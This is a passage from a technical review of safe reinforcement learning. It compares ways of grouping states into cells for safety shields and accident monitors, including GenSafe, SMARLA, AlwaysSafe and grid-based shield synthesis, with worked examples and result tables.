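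If no sensor is available, the shield can be made more cautious. Kim and colleagues used conformal calibration, which sets the shield's threshold from recorded failures, to choose a threshold that would allow about 12 per cent of spills. The threshold was a predicted probability of 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. In new trials with a full bottle, both shields allowed 14 per cent of the pours. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the shield with touch allowed 60 per cent and the camera-only shield allowed 18 per cent. The camera-only shield had less information, so it had to block many more harmless pours to be equally safe.

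### Misleading distances

The observation may contain the relevant information, but that information may have too little effect on the distance between states. Suppose two safe states have the same hazard reading but differ by 0.05 in each of the other 75 readings. The distance between them is 0.05 × √75 ≈ 0.43. If a safe state and an unsafe state differ only in the hazard reading, which is 0.7 in the first and 1 in the second, the distance is 0.3. An unsafe state can therefore be closer to a safe state than another safe state is.

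GenSafe's scaling cannot prevent this, because it gives every reading equal weight. Multiplying the hazard reading by 5 would raise the second distance to 1.5, but someone would have to know which readings matter, or the agent would have to learn the weights from examples of harm. Distances based on recovery trajectories avoid hand-chosen weights but require a simulator.

A learned encoder can have the same weakness, as Mootz and colleagues show with 600 pairs of scenes. Within each pair, only the block's position differs, so the same ball action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. They compared three encoders, each given two successive images and the ball's position and velocity.

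The first encoder learned, without safety labels, to predict its own next output and to infer the ball's actions from its outputs before and after them. It placed the two scenes in a pair about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as the typical distance between different pairs. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder had discarded it. Adding safety labels to the same encoder's training raised this ratio to only 0.011. A separate encoder trained only to predict safety reached 0.88.

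Mootz and colleagues then divided each encoder's output into 100 cells with k-means and the actions into nine cells. They measured the overlap, the share of safe transitions that fell in the same pair of state and action cells as a hazard. An agent that makes one decision per pair must refuse at least this share of safe transitions to refuse every recorded hazard. The shields in the table's last two columns use a trained classifier instead of cells and are conformally calibrated to allow about 2 per cent of hazards.

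| Training of the encoder | Overlap | Scene pairs in one cell | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety labels | 96–97% | 100% | 30% | 39% |
| Safety labels added | 94–96% | 98% | 32% | 32% |
| Safety labels only | 44–46% | 9% | 16% | 72% |

Without a shield, the ball also reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 48 per cent of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7 per cent with the shield based on the third encoder.

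The overlap is a strict measure because a single hazard makes a pair of cells mixed. Each pair had an average of 107 samples, and about 17 per cent of all samples were hazards, so almost all pairs would have been mixed even with random cells. By this measure, the first two encoders did little better than chance. Doubling the number of state cells to 200 lowered the overlap to 84–86 per cent for the first encoder and 37 per cent for the third, so a better encoding reduced the overlap much more than smaller cells did.

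Using cells also led to more rejected safe actions on the best encoding. A rule that refused every mixed pair of cells rejected 42–44 per cent of safe actions in new episodes and allowed slightly more than 1 per cent of hazards. The classifier rejected about 20 per cent of safe actions when calibrated to allow 1 per cent of hazards. However, the third encoder learned from 96,000 labelled transitions, including roughly 16,000 hazards. An agent at the start of training has far fewer examples of harm, and the results come from one simulated maze.

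### Rare and severe events

Averaging the costs in a cell hides how severe they are. If one of 200 samples has a cost of 100 and the rest have none, the mean is 0.5. The mean is also 0.5 if half the samples have a cost of 1 and the rest have none. However, a designer might accept many small costs, such as scratches, but not a single large one, such as a broken arm.

If the severe event occurs once in 1,000 steps in that cell, its expected cost is 0.1. An agent with 200 independent samples has an 82 per cent chance of missing the event and estimating its cost as 0. If the agent does see the event, its estimate is at least 0.5. Every agent's estimate is therefore wrong, even though the average across many agents is right.

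One alternative is to store the average of the worst 5 per cent of costs, known as conditional value at risk. It is 10 in the first case above and 1 in the second, so it distinguishes them. But it uses only ten of the 200 samples, and with 22 samples it is close to the maximum. It also cannot account for an event that the agent has never seen.

Another option is to give severe harm its own cost function and limit. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending GenSafe to several costs by either building a separate model for each or combining them in a weighted sum. The sum needs less computation but again puts scratches and broken arms into a single cost.

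A guarantee can hide a rare type of harm in the same way. All three of Mootz and colleagues' shields allowed about 2 per cent of hazards overall. But the shields based on the first two encoders allowed 15.3 and 11.6 per cent of the hazards caused by the block, compared with 2.9 per cent for the third. Walls evidently cause most of the hazards, so good performance near walls kept the overall rate low despite the failures near the block.

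Calibrating each type of hazard separately would expose this. For a limit of 2 per cent, the method needs at least 49 recorded hazards of each type to set a threshold. That many would be hard to collect for the most serious accidents, and someone has to list the types in advance.

### Unfamiliar states

GenSafe assigns every new state to one of its existing cells. A high assignment probability does not mean the state is familiar, because the probability only measures how well one cell fits the state compared with the others. For example, suppose a Gaussian mixture has two equally common components with means of 0 and 10 and standard deviations of 1. A point at −20 belongs to the first component with a probability of almost exactly 1, even though it is 20 standard deviations from that component's mean.

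The default cost Δ does not solve this problem because it applies only when the agent has never tried an action in a cell. An unfamiliar state can fall into a cell where the agent has tried the action many times without harm. In the quadcopter study, Zhou, Oguz and colleagues treat nearly empty cells as unsafe, but this also fails if the reduction places the unfamiliar state among familiar ones.

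Learned safety predictors have a similar weakness with unfamiliar actions. Nakamura and colleagues trained one version of their shield only on the behaviour of a cautious backup policy. When this shield had to correct an arm that was lifting the bag unsafely, it allowed erratic movements, and the arm spilled sweets in 20 per cent of trials. There were fewer spills when half the training data came from a policy that performed the task. This remedy requires a task policy that already exists and stays fixed, but a learning agent's policy keeps changing.

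The agent can instead abstain by handing control to a backup when its estimate is unreliable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) measures the disagreement in a learned model's predictions and treats a transition as unsafe if it exceeds a threshold. Training also gives such transitions a negative safety value, so the agent learns to avoid actions that lead towards unfamiliar states. A cell method could do the same by adding an "unknown" cell with a high cost.

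Disagreement does not reveal every error, because if an encoder has discarded the block, predictions that depend on its output can agree and all be wrong. The guarantee from conformal calibration holds only if new hazards resemble the recorded ones. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their shields on random actions and then used them with a planner, so the 2 per cent limit did not strictly apply to the planner's actions.

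Abstention also needs a backup that is safe from the current state. The ball in the maze can brake, and in 2,500 test runs it always came to rest with no later contact, but a drone that switches off its rotors falls. Even with a safe backup, frequent abstention can prevent the agent from doing its task. With the shield based on the first encoder, the ball neither collided nor reached the goal in 61 per cent of the episodes with a reachable goal.

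## Grouping states by their consequences

Distance between readings is useful to a safety method only because it helps predict what will happen next. A method can instead compare outcomes directly, putting two states in the same cell if the same actions have the same results in both. A state where a robot has a hazard just ahead in one corner of a room could then share a cell with a state where it has a hazard just ahead in the opposite corner, although most of the readings differ.

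### Five conditions for sharing a cell

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorted earlier proposals into five classes by what the states in a cell must have in common. Several classes use action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Q*(s, a) is the action value under the best policy.

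Abel's definitions use reward. The table replaces reward with cost, so the "safest" action is the one with the lowest achievable cost return. The conditions run from strictest to loosest, and any grouping that meets one also meets those below it.

| What the states in a cell share | What the cell preserves about safety |
|---|---|
| Same model: the cost of each action and its probability of leading to each cell | Immediate costs and cost returns |
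| The cost return of each action, under every policy that acts by cell | Cost returns, but not always immediate costs |
| The lowest achievable cost return after each action | How far the agent can still avoid harm, but not the cost return of its current policy |
| The safest action and its cost return | The danger of the safest action only |
| The safest action | What to do in an emergency, but not how dangerous the state is |

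GenSafe's correction checks both the immediate cost and the cost return of a proposed action, and only the same-model condition preserves both. With γ = 0.99, for example, a cost of 0.99 now and a cost of 1 at the next step give the same cost return, but a limit on immediate cost might block only the first. The loosest condition is the least useful, because braking may be the safest action both for a robot that can still stop and for one that is certain to crash.

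In the original version with rewards, planning with any of the first four conditions finds the policy with the highest return, while planning with the last one can miss it. Walsh, Li and Littman add in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that with the first three conditions, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values from experience, always settles on values that give the best policy. With the fourth, the values may never settle unless the agent's behaviour during learning stays fixed, but choosing the action with the highest value still gives the best policy. With the last, Q-learning can settle on values that give a worse policy.

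These guarantees don't cover safety costs if the definitions use only reward. Abel illustrates abstraction with a hallway in which the agent has to reach the far end, so its sideways position doesn't matter. Suppose the hallway is 20 squares long and 5 wide. Grouping by reward gives 20 cells, one for each row across the hallway. Now suppose the squares along the left wall are hazards that add a safety cost of 1 per step but don't slow the agent. The reward cells stay the same, but each is now mixed, with one hazardous square and four safe ones.

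Grouping by cost gives a different answer. Assume that an agent reaching the far end reappears at the near end in the same column, so that the hallway's length has no effect on cost. A simple procedure finds the cells by repeated splitting:

1. Separate the squares by immediate cost, which gives one cell for the hazards and one for the other four columns.
2. Split any cell whose squares lead to different cells under the same action. The column next to the hazards splits off, because only there does a step to the left lead into the hazard cell.
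3. Repeat until nothing changes. The remaining columns separate one at a time.

The procedure produces five cells, one for each distance from the hazards. States that such a procedure leaves in the same cell are bisimilar, meaning that no sequence of actions can reveal a difference in their costs. To plan for both reward and cost, the agent would need cells whose states match in both, which here means a separate cell for each of the 100 squares. GenSafe could use just the five cost cells, because its main policy pursues reward using the full state.

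### Approximate matches

Hardly any two states in a robot's continuous readings have exactly the same consequences. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore study conditions that allow small differences. One condition groups states if their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action.

Such a tolerance does not define a unique set of cells. With ε = 0.1, a state with a value of 0.08 matches states with values of 0 and 0.16, but those two do not match each other. Rounding avoids the problem. It divides each action value by a width d, rounds up, and groups states with the same results for every action:

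⌈Q*(s, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q*(s′, a) / d⌉ for every action a

However, rounding separates some almost identical states. With d = 0.1, values of 0.099 and 0.101 fall into different intervals. For both versions, Abel gives a limit on how much reward return the agent can lose by planning with the cells. With rounding, the limit is 2dR_max / (1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward for one step. If d = 0.01, R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 200, although no return can exceed 100.

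The same-model condition also has an approximate version, which limits how much costs and transition probabilities can differ within each cell. These limits correspond to ε_C and ε_T in the simulation lemma, so the errors again grow with the square of the effective horizon. Abel notes that finding the smallest possible number of cells is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Terminology varies. Walsh and colleagues treat bisimulation as an example of the same-model class, whereas *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* distinguishes the two and finds that bisimulation allows coarser cells.

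A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no condition with a distance. With cost in place of reward, the distance between two states is

b(s, s′) = max over a of [ |C(s, a) − C(s′, a)| + γ W_a(s, s′) ]

Here W_a(s, s′) is the smallest average distance between the next states after action a, over all ways of pairing the possible next states. Since b appears on both sides, the usual way to compute it is to start with zero everywhere and update repeatedly. The lowest achievable cost returns of two states never differ by more than b.

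Suppose a robot can only drive straight at a hazard, where it incurs a cost of 1 and the run ends. With γ = 0.9, the distance b between the states one and two steps from the hazard is 1.9. It is 0.74 between the states ten and eleven steps away, and 0.01 between those fifty and fifty-one steps away. The Euclidean distance is about the same for all three pairs. A clustering method that used b would place small cells near the hazard, where precision matters, and large ones far from it.

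The metric is often much larger than the difference it bounds. In the first pair, the cost returns are 1 and 0.9, which differ by only 0.1. The metric also takes a maximum over actions, so it separates states because of an action that no sensible policy would take. Using only the current policy's actions would avoid this, but the distances would then change with every policy update.

### SMARLA

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) applies the rounding rule to predict accidents. It monitors an agent that has already learned action values for a small set of discrete actions. It uses only the agent's estimated return for each action, not the state itself. With d = 0.2 and two actions, states with values (1.27, 0.95) and (1.35, 0.85) both fall into cell (7, 5).

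Zolfagharian and colleagues chose this rule because grouping by best action alone seemed too coarse for safety, and the same-model condition requires a model of the environment. They run the agent from many starting points and label each episode safe or unsafe. They represent each episode as a list of ones and zeros showing which cells the agent visited. A random forest, a classifier that averages the predictions of many decision trees, learns to predict the label from this list.

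During a new episode, SMARLA updates the list at every step and recalculates the probability of a violation. It also calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval from the disagreement among the trees, and raises an alarm when the upper end reaches 50 per cent. This interval is less informative than its name suggests, because its width is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of trees. Quadrupling the trees therefore halves the interval without adding any evidence about accidents.

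An early version of the study had two test problems, and a later version added a third. In Cart-Pole, a cart balances a pole and must stay within 2.4 units of the centre of its track. In Mountain-Car, a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill and must not cross the left border. In Highway Driving, a car must avoid collisions on a three-lane road. The results come from 1,000 new episodes of each problem.

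| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the state | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Actions | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Training episodes | 2,200 | 2,200 | 4,000 |
| Unsafe training episodes | 215 | 279 | 222 |
| Width d | 0.11 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Distinct states recorded | 424,962 | 247,035 | 115,730 |
| Cells | 1,659 | 13,171 | 136 |
| Violations predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
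| False alarms | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Safe episodes with a false alarm | 1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Average steps from alarm to violation | 104 | 74 | 3 |
| Fewest steps from alarm to violation | 67 | 57 | 1 |

The results in the first two columns are excellent, but these are easy problems for early prediction. The agent's policy and the motion of the cart and the car are all deterministic, so the starting state determines whether the episode will end in a violation. Mountain-Car's state has only two numbers, and a plain 100-by-100 grid would have fewer cells than SMARLA uses. Zolfagharian and colleagues do not compare SMARLA with a classifier that uses the state itself, so the results do not show that grouping by action values was necessary.

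Highway Driving is a better test, because other vehicles make the outcome less predictable and the car can see only part of the road. SMARLA missed about a third of the collisions there, and about half of its alarms were false. After ten steps, its weighted recall, which equals its accuracy, was 96.6 per cent, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 94.1 per cent. On average, the alarm came with 45 per cent of the episode remaining, but highway episodes last at most 30 steps, so the car had only about three steps to react.

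Waiting for the lower end of the interval to pass 50 per cent removed all 11 false alarms in Cart-Pole and delayed the average alarm from step 41 to step 57. On the highway it removed only 8 of the 46 false alarms. Counting how often the car visited each cell, instead of recording only whether it did, made the classifier more accurate late in the episode but increased the false alarms to 67.

The agent may enter cells that were absent from the classifier's training data. SMARLA could stop the agent when this happens, but Zolfagharian and colleagues ignored such cells because they were rare in the tests. The quadcopter study instead treated nearly empty cells as unsafe.

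### The effect of the width

A large width d merges states that must be distinguished for classification, while a small one produces so many cells that most appear in few training episodes. Results were best with widths from 0.1 to 0.3 in Cart-Pole, 0.06 to 0.6 in Highway Driving and 0.5 to 1,000 in Mountain-Car. Within these ranges, the width still affected how early the monitor became accurate. In Highway Driving with visit counts, a width of 0.9 or more also gave high accuracy, but the predicted probability started every episode above the alarm threshold and fell only as evidence of safety accumulated.

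No value of d works for every task, because d is measured in units of reward. If all rewards were multiplied by ten, d would have to be ten times as large. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) offers a more principled way to choose between coarse and fine cells, using a statistical test with a guarantee for limited data. The method is for agents that learn a model of the environment, so it would need adapting for SMARLA.

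The upper end of the range for Mountain-Car, an interval width of 1,000, is odd. The car receives −1 per step for at most 200 steps and −200 for crossing the border, so no correct action value is below −400. Intervals that wide would put nearly every state in the same cell, and the classifier would have nothing to learn from. The classifier's good results at that width suggest that the agent's learned values were far outside the possible range. Wrong values can still help a classifier if they differ consistently between safe and dangerous states, but the guarantees for optimal action values would not apply.

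### Reward values and the order of visits

SMARLA depends on the reward reflecting danger, as it does in all three of its test problems. A violation in Cart-Pole ends the episode, which stops the reward of 1 per step. Mountain-Car has its penalty of 200, and Highway Driving has a penalty of 10 for a collision. A constrained problem, however, deliberately keeps cost out of the reward. For example, a robot in Safety-Gymnasium might have two equally long routes to the goal, one of them across a hazard. States at the same point along the two routes can have identical action values, so no choice of d would separate them.

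A penalty in the reward does not fully solve this, because an action value combines progress and danger in one number. If the penalty for a collision is 10, a fast car with an expected reward of 11 before the penalty and a 30 per cent chance of crashing has a value of 8, the same as a slow car with an expected reward of 8 and no chance of crashing.

Learned values can also fail to reflect a real penalty. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross a small grid-world island, where stepping into the water brought a penalty and ended the episode. After early accidents, the agent gave low values to every state, even those well inland, and stayed safe by moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to the agent's input, its values separated risky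 squares from safe ones and it learned to reach the goal. SMARLA's cells would probably have been of little use for the agent without this input.

The list of visited cells also omits the order in which the agent visited them. A car that closes in on a lorry and then drops back visits the same two cells as a car that starts far behind the lorry and closes in, but only the second car is in danger. A cell also stays on the list until the end of the episode, so a near miss in the first few steps affects every later prediction. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that the order is missing and suggest using the sequence of cells in future work. Recording the agent's current cell alongside the list would be a simpler first step.

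Rounding cost returns instead of reward returns would account for cost and reward being separate. But the agent would then need reliable estimates of the cost return for every action, which GenSafe lacks at the start of training.

### Keeping only what affects cost

*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) assumes that an expert supplies a small model of the cost, so that it doesn't have to be estimated from experience. The state of its CMDP consists of separate features, many of which matter only for reward. The safety model keeps only the features that affect the cost, either directly or through the later values of other features. In Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task, for example, it could omit the position of the goal. It could omit less in the Button task, because the target determines which buttons incur a cost when pressed.

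This is the same-model condition with cost in place of reward, and the grouping preserves the expected cost of a policy exactly. From the safety model, AlwaysSafe computes an abstract policy that is certain to meet the cost limit. That policy may earn little reward, since it cannot use the missing features. The agent therefore also looks for a policy over the full state, as follows:

1. From its data so far, it forms a set of possible environments that contains the true one with high probability.
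2. It computes a policy for the full state and checks whether that policy meets the cost limit in every environment in the set.
3. If the policy fails, the agent lowers the limit, computes a more cautious policy and checks it against the original limit.
4. If no limit produces an acceptable policy, the agent uses the abstract policy for the next episode. The new data shrink the set, and the search starts again.

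Simão and colleagues tested this in a grid world where walking close to a cliff has a cost. Over 5,000 episodes, AlwaysSafe never exceeded the cost limit and eventually matched the best policy's reward. The comparison algorithm, OptCMDP, explores unknown areas optimistically and can violate the limit in early episodes. AlwaysSafe stayed within the limit even when reward and safety conflicted. When they agreed, it learned faster because the cost limit ruled out poor actions.

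As in any CMDP, the limit applies to the expected cost, so a single episode can exceed it. The guarantee relies entirely on the expert's model. If the expert omits a feature that affects the cost, the abstract policy may be unsafe from the first episode. Simão and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the expert knows these features, because nobody should deploy a learning agent without understanding its dangers. That assumption is more plausible for a grid with a cliff than for a robot that takes 76 readings among moving gremlins.

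### Predicting the steps until a cost

Mani and colleagues use the agent's own experience to train a network, the steps-to-cost model, to predict how many steps will pass before the agent reaches an unsafe state. If a robot enters a hazard at step 40, the state at step 37 gets the label 3. If the whole episode is safe, every state gets the largest label, which is the model's horizon.

The network outputs a probability for each range of steps and trains by minimising −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct range. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, while 0.1 gives 2.30. A full distribution contains more information than an average, so it can distinguish a state that always leads to a hazard in ten steps from one that leads there in either two or eighteen.

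The agent receives these probabilities alongside its usual readings. Mani and colleagues added them to four constrained algorithms on four tasks, with five random seeds each. Each arrow in the table points from the result without these probabilities to the result with them. The Pen task requires a robot hand to turn a pen without dropping it.

| Algorithm | Failures, Pen | Total cost, driving | Reward, Goal | Cost per 100 steps, Goal |
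|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 → 4,797 | 2,715 → 1,997 | 6.25 → 11.63 | 1.61 → 1.49 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 → 5,311 | 2,471 → 2,001 | 2.96 → 7.31 | 1.09 → 1.07 |
| Sauté RL | 9,100 → 6,316 | 10,170 → 8,682 | 3.63 → 4.46 | 1.08 → 1.05 |
| CRPO | 5,752 → 4,626 | 2,966 → 2,889 | 7.49 → 10.49 | 1.58 → 1.51 |

Harm fell in all 16 combinations of algorithm and task, and reward or success rose in 15. Failures in the Pen task fell by 20 to 31 per cent, but costs on the Goal and Button tasks, where GenSafe was also tested, fell by only 2 to 7 per cent. The main benefit on those two tasks was higher reward, apparently because the agent no longer had to avoid large areas to stay within the limit.

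The method's predictions would be a natural basis for dividing the states into cells, though the method does not do this itself. States with similar predicted distributions could share a cell even if the hazard lies in different directions. Such cells would show how close the danger is but not how to avoid it, because the model takes only the state as input. Correcting actions would require a model that also takes the action as input.

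The labels also depend on the policy. A cautious robot may pass a hazard many times without entering it, so the states beside the hazard get safe labels. Mani and colleagues train on data from many past policies to make the predictions more general, but discard the oldest samples to keep them relevant. GenSafe's averages involve the same compromise. In *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Cen, Yao and colleagues take a related approach by training an encoder to extract safety information from the raw state, using a safety measure that is easier to learn than the cost.

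### The circularity problem

Grouping states by their consequences requires estimates of those consequences, such as the cost return of each action, but the cells were meant to supply those estimates. Walsh and colleagues write that conditions based on optimal values have "admittedly daunting discovery times", since the agent must first solve the problem. Jong and Stone say more generally, in their slides on state abstraction, that "discovering structure is harder than learning policies". *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) says it is unclear how to find groupings based on action values under a given policy.

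If an agent starts with rough cells, estimates their costs and regroups the states by those estimates, it can merge cells but never split a mixed one, however often it repeats the process, because all states in a cell have the same estimate. Splitting a cell requires the recorded outcomes of individual states, and an agent at the start of training has few that involve harm. At the rate Ji and colleagues measured for PPO on the Goal task, 20,000 steps would include about 960 unsafe ones, many of them from the same encounters. The best encoder in the study by Mootz and colleagues learned from far more unsafe steps.

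The agent can also get its knowledge of consequences from elsewhere. AlwaysSafe takes it from an expert, and the quadcopter study took it from a simulator. SMARLA gets this knowledge only after the agent has finished training, which is too late to prevent accidents during learning. Walsh and colleagues, like Jong and Stone, propose transferring this knowledge from easier tasks. Their algorithm solves several practice tasks, finds the features that matter in at least one of them, and ignores all other features in the new task.

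In their example, a grid world has four features: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Grouping by optimal action values keeps the colour and both coordinates, which is enough to find the best policy. Grouping by best action alone keeps just one coordinate, and planning with it gives a worse policy. The results depend on having enough practice tasks. If a robot practised only in rooms with fixed hazards, the algorithm would discard the gremlin readings as irrelevant, and the robot would be unable to detect gremlins when it first entered a room that had them.

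Distances between readings avoid the circularity because they can be computed without examples of harm. GenSafe's t-SNE map therefore has an advantage in the first rounds of training, although grouping states by their consequences would make better cells once the agent had enough data to do so.

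## Cells that bound the worst case

Most of the cells described so far store averages, which can hide a dangerous spot in a mostly safe cell. A cell can also store a claim that holds for every state in it, for example that a robot anywhere in the cell can avoid the hazard by braking. Such a claim doesn't depend on which parts of the cell the agent has visited, but establishing it takes much more knowledge.

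### Computing a grid shield

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, build shields from claims of this kind. They place a grid over the original state and use a model of the system to work out where each action can lead. An action a connects cell X to cell X′ if it can take at least one state in X to at least one state in X′:

X → X′ under a, if p(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in X and some s′ in X′

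Here p is the probability density of the next state. Only whether it is above zero matters, so an unlikely outcome counts as much as a likely one. The algorithm then removes cells:

1. Remove every cell that contains an unsafe state.
2. Remove every remaining cell in which each action has at least one successor among the removed cells.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

In each remaining cell, the shield allows exactly those actions whose successor cells all remain too. An agent that starts in one of these cells therefore always has an allowed action, and no sequence of allowed actions can take it to an unsafe state.

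Suppose a robot on a 5-metre track can either drive or brake at each step. Driving moves it forward 1 metre. Braking holds it still, except on a patch of ice between 2.5 and 4 metres, where it slides forward 0.5 metres. The last metre of the track is a hazard. The track is divided into cells 1 metre long.

| Cell | Position | Driving leads to | Braking leads to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 m | 2 | 1 | Stays, both actions allowed |
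| 2 | 1–2 m | 3 | 2 | Stays, only braking allowed |
| 3 | 2–3 m | 4 | 3 or 4 | Removed in the second round |
| 4 | 3–4 m | 5 | 4 or 5 | Removed in the first round |
| 5 | 4–5 m | – | – | Removed at the start |

The first round removes cell 4 because both of its actions can lead to the hazard. This leaves cell 3 without a safe action, so the second round removes it too. The third round changes nothing, because a robot in cell 1 or 2 can always brake.

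A model like GenSafe's would instead record how often braking in cell 3 led to cell 4, which depends on how often the robot visits the icy half. The shield removes cell 3 regardless of that frequency, including the half metre of track where the robot could have stopped safely. With half-metre cells, the shield would remove only the ice and the hazard.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee depends first on a correct model of the dynamics. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. The model must also cover the time between steps. If the shield checks safety only after each step, a robot that moves 1 metre per step could pass through a hazard less than 1 metre wide undetected.

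Second, the calculation must find every cell that an action can reach. Including too many cells makes the shield more cautious, but missing one can make it unsafe. Often the exact set of cells can't be computed. For hybrid systems, where sudden events such as bounces interrupt smooth motion, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Brorholt and colleagues therefore simulate a sample of states from each cell, and they claim only statistical evidence that the resulting shields are safe.

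*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later tool that spaces n samples evenly along each dimension of a cell. On the icy track, n = 1 would test only the lower edge of each cell. Braking at 2 metres holds the robot still, and braking at 3 metres leaves it at 3.5, still in cell 4, so the shield would keep both cells and let the robot drive onto the ice. With n = 4, the samples would reveal this ice but miss a patch between 2.4 and 2.6 metres. Four samples per dimension also requires 16 simulations per cell and action in two dimensions, and nearly 17 million in twelve.

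Third, the cells must cover everything the system can reach. Uppaal Coshy was designed for models whose limits may be hard to determine, such as the top speed of a bouncing ball, so it adds one extra cell for all states outside the grid. The user can declare this cell safe or unsafe. If they declare it unsafe, the shield prevents a player from hitting a ball that is already moving fast.

The grid must also include every variable that affects safety. When a user leaves a variable out of the grid, Uppaal Coshy gives it the same default value in every simulation. This is harmless for a variable that only counts rewards. But if a heavier load made the robot slide further on the ice, a shield computed for an empty robot would not guarantee the safety of a loaded one.

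A clustered t-SNE map such as GenSafe's meets none of these requirements. GenSafe has recorded transitions but no model of the dynamics. Once the agent has tried an action in a cell, any outcome it has not seen gets a probability of zero. Bounding the possible outcomes requires knowing which states belong to the cell, but the network may map very different 76-dimensional states to the same region. The mixture model assigns every possible state to some cell, but the agent has evidence only about the states it has visited.

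### Fitting the grid to the dynamics

Coarse cells can make a safe system appear unsafe. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an object that circles a round obstacle at a constant distance and never hits it. On a grid of 16 square cells, however, each cell contains some state that leads to a cell already removed as unsafe, so eventually no cells remain. Because the grid records only which cell the object is in, small errors in its position add up until it appears to be on a collision course.

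They solve this by changing the coordinates to the angle and the distance from the centre. The object then stays in the same row of cells for ever, and the algorithm removes only the cells that overlap the obstacle.

In general, a function f takes each original state to a point in the new space, where the grid is. To find the successors of a new cell X, the method takes all the original states that f sends to X, applies the original dynamics δ and transforms the results:

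successors of X under a = f( δ( f⁻¹(X), a ) )

Brorholt and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In the first, a satellite must avoid several round obstacles and stay within a set distance of the centre. They again used the angle and the distance. In the second, a player must keep a ball bouncing but can hit it only when it is at least 4 metres up. They kept velocity but replaced height with energy, which is constant in free fall.

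The third task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. They knew of no useful constant for this task, so they estimated the shape of the safe region instead. A 20 by 20 grid in the original coordinates ended with no safe cells, so they stopped removing cells after three steps and fitted a cubic curve midway between the boundaries of the cells that remained. Measuring the pole's angular velocity from this curve made the boundaries flatter, and a grid with the same number of cells then produced a usable shield.

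| Task | Cells, original | Cells, transformed | Time, original | Time, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

The paper's abstract claims an improvement of several orders of magnitude, but only the ball comes close, with 800 times fewer cells. The number of cells falls 6.5-fold for the satellite and about twofold for the cart-pole. These ratios are approximate because Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye to make each pair of shields look similar.

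A shield for the transformed cells provably keeps the original system safe too. The transformation may merge states, as long as the calculation follows all of them. For example, energy and height do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling. With those coordinates, the calculation has to allow for both, and every cell ends up marked unsafe, so the shield is useless but never treats a dangerous state as safe.

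The proof has a gap if f merges a safe state with an unsafe one. A point in the new space meets the published condition if at least one of the original states that f maps to it is safe, so the merged point would meet it. Requiring all of those states to be safe would close the gap. The problem doesn't arise in the case studies, where only the cart-pole shield discards variables. Those variables, the cart's position and velocity, affect neither the pole's motion nor its safety limit. Brorholt and colleagues note that approximate reductions to fewer dimensions, which include t-SNE maps, generally lose formal guarantees.

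Their own shields also lack the full guarantee because they use sampled successors. For the ball in its original coordinates, sampling took 19 minutes, while a method with guaranteed bounds took 41 hours.

### Boxes around observed failures

These shields need a model before learning starts. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, instead build cells from the agent's experience. They look for the smallest set of polyhedra, regions with flat sides, that covers every unsafe state the agent has observed. The polyhedra may also cover some observed safe states, up to a tolerance of 5 or 15 per cent depending on the task. In practice, the polyhedra are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

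When the agent finds an unsafe state in a cell marked safe, the method splits that cell. It also merges neighbouring cells that have the same label and similar transition probabilities. This keeps the cells small near known dangers and large elsewhere, and it reduced one task from 3,200 states to 30 cells.

A statistical test monitors how often the agent violates safety, and learning in the real environment pauses if the rate appears to exceed a tolerated level λ. A solver then searches the model built from these cells for a counterexample, a near-minimal set of cells and actions that leads to an unsafe state with a probability above λ. The agent trains on simulated runs through this counterexample. These runs replay transitions the agent has recorded and end with a penalty when it reaches an unsafe state. The agent then returns to the real environment, where it is less likely to choose the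 actions that led to failure.

Every unsafe state the agent has observed is certain to lie in an unsafe cell. This guarantee does not cover unvisited states, since the whole space counts as safe at the start. Ji and Filieri also argue that the share of safe states in unsafe cells eventually falls below any chosen level with high probability, and that learning converges to a safe policy with the highest reward if one exists. The second argument relies on the convergence of Q-learning with a finite set of states, so it does not directly cover their two continuous tasks, where the agent uses a neural network. Neither result limits the number of accidents during learning, because the method discourages actions without blocking them.

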